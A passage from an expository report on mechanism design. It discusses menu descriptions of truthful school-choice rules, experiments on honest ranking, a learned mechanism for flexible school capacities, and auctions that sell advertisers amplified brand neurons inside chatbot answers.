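The same reasoning applies to schools with several places. A school is on a student's menu if it has a free place or holds a student whose priority is lower than hers. The proof treats each place as a separate school with the same priorities.

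### Descriptions that show truthfulness or feasibility

The usual description of deferred acceptance makes it clear that no school exceeds its capacity, and the menu description makes it clear that honesty is best, but neither description makes both clear. Serial dictatorship makes both clear.

*Top trading cycles* is another truthful rule. In its usual description, every student points to their favourite remaining school, and every school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. Whenever the pointers form a cycle, the students in it get the schools they point to and leave. The organiser can carry out the cycles in any order without changing the result, so the description needs only a small change to show Ann's menu. The organiser leaves her until last, and her menu is the schools that remain. In the example, Ben points to Hill, Hill to Carla, Carla to Lake and Lake to Ben.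 Ben and Carla get their first choices, and Ann's menu is Park.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small change does the same for deferred acceptance. The usual description reads each student's ranking from the top down and stores only one provisional matching. A description that reads rankings in this order, computes Ann's menu before reading her ranking, and then finds everyone's place needs memory that grows with the square of the number of students. For 1,000 students and 1,000 one-place schools, it needs at least about 62,500 bits, while writing down a matching takes about 8,500.

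The proof constructs cases where Ann's menu depends on the last entries in other students' rankings, so the description has to read those rankings to the end before it can use hers. The other students' placements depend on both her choice and details in the middle of their rankings. Since the description cannot reread the rankings, it has to store all these details.

The theorem does not cover descriptions in which the schools make the offers. Gonczarowski and colleagues found one that uses short notes to give both the menu and the full matching, but they consider it too convoluted to use in practice.

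### Whether people see that honesty is best

People can fail to realise that a rule is truthful. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied highly educated applicants in a real deferred acceptance system. The organisers had told applicants in several ways that honesty was best, but a large fraction still ranked an unfunded place above a funded place in the same programme.

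In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) tested 324 parents and 216 students in the laboratory. Participants ranked seven schools and were paid according to the school they got, with up to 55 pounds for a first choice. Only 26 per cent of parents ranked all seven schools honestly under deferred acceptance, although 88 per cent of participants had passed quizzes on the rules. Honesty was about as common under two rules that are not truthful, at 29 and 23 per cent.

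Under deferred acceptance, no false ranking earned anyone more than a truthful one would have, and most did not change the person's school. So many mistakes are harmless because a false ranking hurts a student only if it places another school on their menu above their favourite one there. Ann's menu is Park alone, so she gets Park whatever order she puts the three schools in. Because mistakes are so often harmless, it is also hard to learn from experience that honesty is best.

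Gonczarowski and colleagues tested menu descriptions on two simpler mechanisms. One was *median voting*, where three people vote for candidates arranged on a line and the middle vote wins. If the other two vote for candidates 2 and 6, the third voter's menu is candidates 2 to 6, and the winner is whichever of these is closest to the third voter's own vote. In a preregistered experiment, 100 participants read the usual description and another 100 read the menu description. The first group voted honestly 70 per cent of the time and the second group 80 per cent.

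In the menu group, the 68 participants who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt voted honestly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the rest. Among participants given the usual description, the corresponding rates were almost the same (70 and 67 per cent). But the usual description was easier to understand, and 88 participants made no mistakes with it, so the 68 may have been more able to begin with. For a second-price auction with five bidders, the two descriptions led to equally honest bidding.

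In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025) found that a menu description also increases honesty under top trading cycles, especially among people who are good with numbers.

The most direct evidence on deferred acceptance comes from Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas (2024), who gave five groups of participants different information. The first group read the usual description, and the second read the full menu description. The third read only a short statement that other people's rankings determine a participant's menu and that the participant gets their favourite school on it. The fourth read a textbook-style definition of truthfulness, and the fifth received none of this information.

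Many participants learned to calculate results from either full description, but this did not teach them that ranking honestly is best. The group given the short menu statement did significantly better than the other groups on tests of that point. The effects on behaviour were small on average, but participants whose understanding was above a certain level ranked honestly at very high rates. Better understanding may have made them more honest, but people who do well on such tests may also differ in other ways.

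Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, suggests another way to help students rank schools honestly, which is to draw their attention to swaps of neighbouring schools in a ranking. A swap affects the result only if both schools are on the student's menu and no school ranked above them is. In that case, the student does better with the preferred school first. A student could therefore correct a false ranking one swap at a time, without comparing two very different rankings. Zhang predicts that this approach will increase honesty, and plans an experiment to test it.

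### Learned menus for schools with flexible capacity

Deferred acceptance relies on each school having its own fixed capacity. Sun and Yokoo (2026), in *MenuNet*, consider schools that may exceed their planned capacities by a combined total of at most $k$ students. In this setting, a stable matching may not exist.

Suppose Hill and Lake are both full but may admit one extra student between them. Ann prefers Lake and Ben prefers Hill, but Ann has priority at Hill and Ben at Lake. If Ann gets Lake, Ben has justified envy. If she gets Hill, the result is wasteful, because she could move to Lake without exceeding the limit. The same problems arise if Ben gets the extra place, and leaving it empty is also wasteful.

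Sun and Yokoo train a neural network to balance envy against waste and to spread both fairly evenly among the students. Their MenuNet is not the same as the auction method of that name that Shen and colleagues published in 2019. For each student, the network takes the *other* students' preferences, the priorities and the capacities, and computes the probability that each school is open to that student. The student then gets the highest-ranked school that turns out to be open. If $p_j$ is the probability that the student's $j$-th choice is open, the chance of getting it is

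$$P_j = p_j \prod_{l<j} (1 - p_l).$$

The district can randomly draw which schools are open before looking at the student's own ranking. It then assigns the student the open school they ranked highest, so a truthful ranking is best whatever the draw. Sun and Yokoo prove this with the same kind of swap that Zhang uses. Suppose Hill is open with probability 0.3 and Lake, independently, with probability 0.6, and Ann values them at 1 and 0.5. Ranking Hill first gives her $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.51$ on average, while ranking Lake first gives her $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.42$.

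Truthfulness therefore holds however well the training goes, but the capacity limit is not guaranteed. Training penalises the network if the *expected* numbers of students exceed the schools' capacities by more than $k$ in total. In the tests, the expected excess stayed close to this limit and went slightly over it in a few markets.

Even when the expected numbers respect the limit, the actual numbers may not. Suppose 1,000 students compete for ten schools with 60 places each, and the limit $k$ is 50. If every student has a 6.5 per cent chance of each school, each school expects 65 students, and the expected numbers exceed the places by 50 in total. But if the district draws each student's result independently, some schools will get more than 65 students and others fewer, and the actual excess will average about 62. Rejecting the surplus students afterwards could make lying worthwhile, as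 halving shares of the disc did in the auction.

The district can solve this problem by drawing all the results jointly. A theorem by Budish, Che, Kojima and Milgrom (2013) implies that this is always possible for a limit on the total excess, although Sun and Yokoo, who cite the theorem, write that it may be impossible. A joint draw can preserve every student's probabilities while keeping the number of students at each school equal to its expected value, rounded up or down, and likewise the combined number at all the schools whose expected numbers exceed their capacity. No other school then goes over its capacity, so the total excess never exceeds $k$ if the expected excess does not. Honesty remains best on average, since each student's probabilities stay the same. However, there is still no guarantee that the network's expected numbers respect the limit.

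Sun and Yokoo tested markets with 10 schools and 100 to 2,000 students. The schools had places for 60 per cent of the students, and the permitted excess was 5 per cent of the number of students. MenuNet produced less envy than serial dictatorship in a random order and less waste than deferred acceptance. Students' average satisfaction was slightly lower under MenuNet than under either rule. Training MenuNet for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

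These comparisons are weak tests. Random serial dictatorship ignores priorities, so it produces a lot of envy. The version of deferred acceptance used here divides the extra places among the schools in advance, regardless of demand, so some go unused. As Sun and Yokoo describe it, the version of serial dictatorship also limits only the total number of students admitted. With 600 places and a permitted excess of 50, it could put 650 students in one popular school, so part of its advantage in satisfaction may come from a looser limit.

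A more demanding test would compare MenuNet with a coin toss between deferred acceptance and a serial dictatorship that respects the limit on the excess. The coin toss would also be truthful and would never break the limit, and its levels of envy and waste would probably fall between those of the two rules. Sun and Yokoo do not make this comparison.

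## Advertising inside chatbot answers: choices that are only nearly independent

A chatbot can recommend several brands in one answer, whereas a school place can go to only one student. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose selling each advertiser a degree of emphasis in a language model's answers. The platform can carry out any combination of degrees, so it can always give every advertiser the menu entry they choose. However, the auction is truthful only if each advertiser's clicks do not depend on the other advertisers' degrees of emphasis.

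Chatbot advertising already exists, but in a different form from a neuron auction. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT by October 2026. A neuron auction sells influence over the chatbot's answers, which OpenAI's rules for ads prohibit, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

### What the advertisers buy

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes many numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron. Some neurons mainly raise the chance that the model will name a particular brand.

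To find them, Yun and colleagues give the model unfinished sentences such as "For a reliable flight on a major US carrier, I would book". They calculate how much each neuron's activation adds to the log-probability that the next word is "Delta", and average the result over several such sentences. They then subtract the neuron's average contribution to competing brands, so a neuron that promotes airlines in general doesn't count as a Delta neuron.

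Each advertiser buys a number of neurons. If an airline buys 200, the platform doubles the activations of its 200 highest-ranked neurons at every token of the answer. The platform doesn't change the user's question or add advertising text to the prompt. In tests, multiplying the activations by 1.5 or less had little effect, while tripling them often made the model repeat the brand name over and over.

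Doubling neurons for several brands at once can also destabilise the model. The platform therefore rescales all the activations in a layer afterwards to restore the original sum of their squares.

### The menu and the users' interests

As in GemNet, a neural network computes each advertiser's prices from the other bids, but here the levels on the menu are fixed in advance. If a click is worth $t_i$ to advertiser $i$, the mechanism picks the level $k$ with the highest

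$$t_i\, C(k) - \pi_i(k;\, t'_{-i}),$$

where $C(k)$ is the estimated click rate at that level. Level 0 is always free. Training adjusts the prices to raise

$$\sum_i \pi_i(k_i;\, t'_{-i}) + w\, q(k_1, \dots, k_n),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer for the user and $w$ is the weight the platform gives it.

The published formula softens the advertisers' choices in the first term but not in the second. A tiny price change almost never alters an exact choice, so $q$ would have no effect on gradient-based training. Since the reported results do change with $w$, the software presumably softens the choices in both terms.

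The estimates of clicks and quality come from a language model that rates answers from 1 to 5, guided by examples that people scored. The click rating measures how willing a user would be to follow the advertiser's link, and the quality ratings measure relevance and coherence. Neither quality rating measures whether readers can tell that a brand has paid for its prominence.

In one example, a user wants to donate after seeing news of a humanitarian crisis. With Unicef's level held fixed, the Red Cross would choose one of three levels, depending on how much it values a click:

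| Neurons | Price | The Red Cross in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a brief mention |
| 200 | 0.372 | more detail, with a link to the official website |
| 700 | 0.4191 | much earlier in the answer |

The first 200 neurons cost 0.372 and the next 500 cost only 0.047. Some types choose the middle level of 200, so the extra 500 neurons must add less than 13 per cent as many clicks as the first 200. Otherwise, anyone willing to pay for 200 would prefer 700.

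The platform has reason to sell the middle level only because it also cares about users. In the experiments, advertisers' values for a click are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose the platform wanted only revenue and clicks depended only on an advertiser's own level. Then, by Myerson's result for a single good, it would do best to charge everyone the same fixed price for the level with the most clicks, whatever the others bid. The quality term can justify selling a less intrusive level and can also make one advertiser's prices depend on another's bid, for example if an answer reads naturally with one promoted brand but not with two.

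Raising $w$ improved the users' scores and reduced revenue. In one test, revenue and the advertisers' utility fell to zero as $w$ grew, while in another both stayed large even when users were well served. Yun and colleagues also report much higher revenue than VCG, but this is a weak comparison. With $w = 0$, VCG would earn nothing if the advertisers' levels were fully independent, because no advertiser would harm another.

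### How much the brands interfere

Yun and colleagues tested 100 two-brand combinations on three models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3-8B. For each combination they wrote three questions that suited both brands, and varied each brand's level from 0 to 800 neurons in steps of 100. They also tested 20 three-brand combinations on Qwen3-4B, with up to 600 neurons per brand. They mostly counted how often the answers mentioned each brand, because these counts showed much the same pattern as the click ratings and were less noisy.

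A brand's mentions rose with its own level and depended less on the other brands' levels. Yun and colleagues attribute this to neurons for different brands lying in nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, so that pushing the activations in one direction barely moves them in another. They acknowledge that some interaction is inevitable.

The rescaling step is one source of this dependence. Suppose Ann and Ben each advertise a hotel, and each hotel's neurons account for 10 per cent of the sum of squared activations in a layer. If only Ann buys, doubling her activations raises the sum to 130 per cent of the original. After rescaling, her activations are $2/\sqrt{1.3} \approx 1.75$ times their original size. If Ben buys too, the sum rises to 160 per cent and her multiplier falls to $2/\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.58$. The real shares may be much smaller, but Ben's purchase always weakens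 Ann's emphasis when their neurons are in the same layer.

More generally, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes steering several of a model's behaviours at once as a continuing challenge. The researchers train gates that adjust the strength of each intervention to account for how it interacts with the others.

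Clicks can affect one another even if mentions don't, because a user who follows one link may not follow another. In *What makes them click* (2010), a study of search advertising, Jeziorski and Segal estimate that users would click 40 per cent more often if ads faced no competition from other ads.

### How a lie could pay

Yun and colleagues state that their auction guarantees truthfulness. Ann's report does not affect her own prices, but it affects Ben's. A different price may change the level he buys, which affects her clicks. The following example is this report's own analysis and uses invented numbers.

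Suppose the only levels are 0 and 700 neurons. A hotel gets no clicks at level 0. At level 700, it gets a click from 50 per cent of answers if the other hotel is at level 0, and from 45 per cent if both are at 700. The mechanism uses the average, $C(700) = 0.475$. To protect users from answers that promote two hotels, it charges each advertiser 30 cents per answer if the other reports a value below 90 cents per click, and 40 cents otherwise.

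A click is worth 80 cents to Ann and 70 cents to Ben, who reports honestly. Ann's price is 30 cents whatever she reports, and the mechanism estimates that level 700 is worth $0.475 \times 70 = 33.25$ cents to Ben.

| Ann's report | Ben's price | Ben's level | Ann's click rate | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 30 cents | 700 | 45% | $0.45 \times 80 - 30 = 6$ cents |
| 95 cents | 40 cents | 0 | 50% | $0.50 \times 80 - 30 = 10$ cents |

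Ann gains 4 cents by exaggerating. This is worthwhile even if she doesn't know Ben's value. If his value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar, she earns about 8.4 cents on average by reporting 95 cents and about 7.9 cents by reporting honestly, even though the lie sometimes makes her buy at a loss.

Individual rationality can fail too. If a click were worth 64 cents to Ann, the mechanism would estimate the value of level 700 to her at 30.4 cents and sell it to her for 30 cents. With Ben also at level 700, she would get only 28.8 cents' worth of clicks, less than she would pay.

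The set of level pairs is a product, but that alone does not make utility local. Ann also cares about what Ben gets, as in the program that let users exchange files. If each advertiser's local outcome were their own click rate instead, the set of possible outcomes would no longer be a product, because either hotel can have a click rate of 50 per cent, but not both at once.

### Measuring the possible gain

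The possible gain from lying is small if the interaction is small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the estimate $C(k)$ and an advertiser's actual click rate at level $k$, over all their own levels and all combinations of the others' levels. An honest advertiser of type $t_i$ gets the entry that is best according to the estimates, and its true utility is at most $t_i\varepsilon$ below its estimated utility. A lie leads to an entry that is no better according to the estimates, and whose true utility is at most $t_i\varepsilon$ above its estimated utility. Hence

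$$\text{gain from lying} \;\le\; 2\, t_i\, \varepsilon .$$

In the hotel example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.025, so the bound for Ann is $2 \times 80 \times 0.025 = 4$ cents, which is exactly what she gained. The same reasoning shows that an honest advertiser can lose at most $t_i\varepsilon$ by taking part. The bound also covers errors in $C$ unrelated to the other advertisers.

The published heatmaps are not enough to calculate $\varepsilon$. They average over brand pairs, so pairs in which one brand helps the other can cancel out pairs in which it hurts. They also rescale each brand's results so that the largest increase equals 1, and they count mentions instead of clicks. The experiments already cover a suitable grid of levels, but calculating $\varepsilon$ requires the largest change in a brand's click rate as the rival's level varies, for each pair and each of the brand's own levels.

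The search-ad estimate suggests that this change could be large. If users would click 40 per cent more without competition, competition removes about 29 per cent of the clicks. That loss would cut Ann's click rate from 50 to about 36 per cent when Ben buys. It would also raise the bound on her gain to about 11 cents, even if the mechanism used the midpoint as its estimate.

### Pricing the whole answer

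Fixing the prices in advance would stop Ann from influencing Ben's choice, but the mechanism could still choose a level that isn't best for her. An exact solution has to account for the whole combination of levels. In Nisan's general form of the taxation principle, which covers this case, each player faces a price for every global outcome they could bring about, and the mechanism must choose an outcome that is best for each player at that player's own prices.

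*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) presents such auctions for ads placed inside generated text, where every click rate depends on all the ads shown. In one of its models, users compare the ads and click on at most one, so two ads that would each get a 20 per cent click rate alone get about 17 per cent each when shown together. In the other, users read in order and stop at the first click, so the second ad gets 16 per cent.

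The auction multiplies each advertiser's virtual value by its click rate and chooses the combination with the highest total. Bidding more then never lowers an advertiser's click rate, so Myerson's payment formula makes honesty optimal. In the hotel example, with values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 dollar, this auction promotes both hotels and charges Ann 23.5 cents and Ben 24 cents. If Ann reports 95 cents, the outcome and her payment stay the same. The platform could also add the quality of the answer to the total, like the bonus in an affine maximiser.

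But the platform needs click rates for every combination. With nine levels each, two advertisers have 81 combinations, and ten have about 3.5 billion. Balseiro and colleagues avoid searching every combination in the first model because a linear program can exploit the structure of the model's formula. The effects of amplified neurons may not follow any such formula.

In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead train the language model to take bids into account, using predicted clicks on the complete answer. This captures interactions between ads without extra computation for each query. But their auction charges advertisers according to their own bids, so an advertiser who wants to maximize value minus payment can gain by bidding below its true value.

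*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact truthfulness in theory when only one advertiser wins. Before each token, every advertiser reports how much each possible next token would improve their prospects. The reports affect both the wording and the advertisers' chances of winning, so they determine the probability of each pair of finished answer and winner. The payments come from a convex function whose slopes are these probabilities, just as the slopes of indirect utility give a player's outcome under a menu. The proof therefore allows an advertiser's value to depend on the entire answer. But it assumes that losing advertisers don't care what the answer contains, which would be false for a hotel that loses customers when the chatbot praises its rival.
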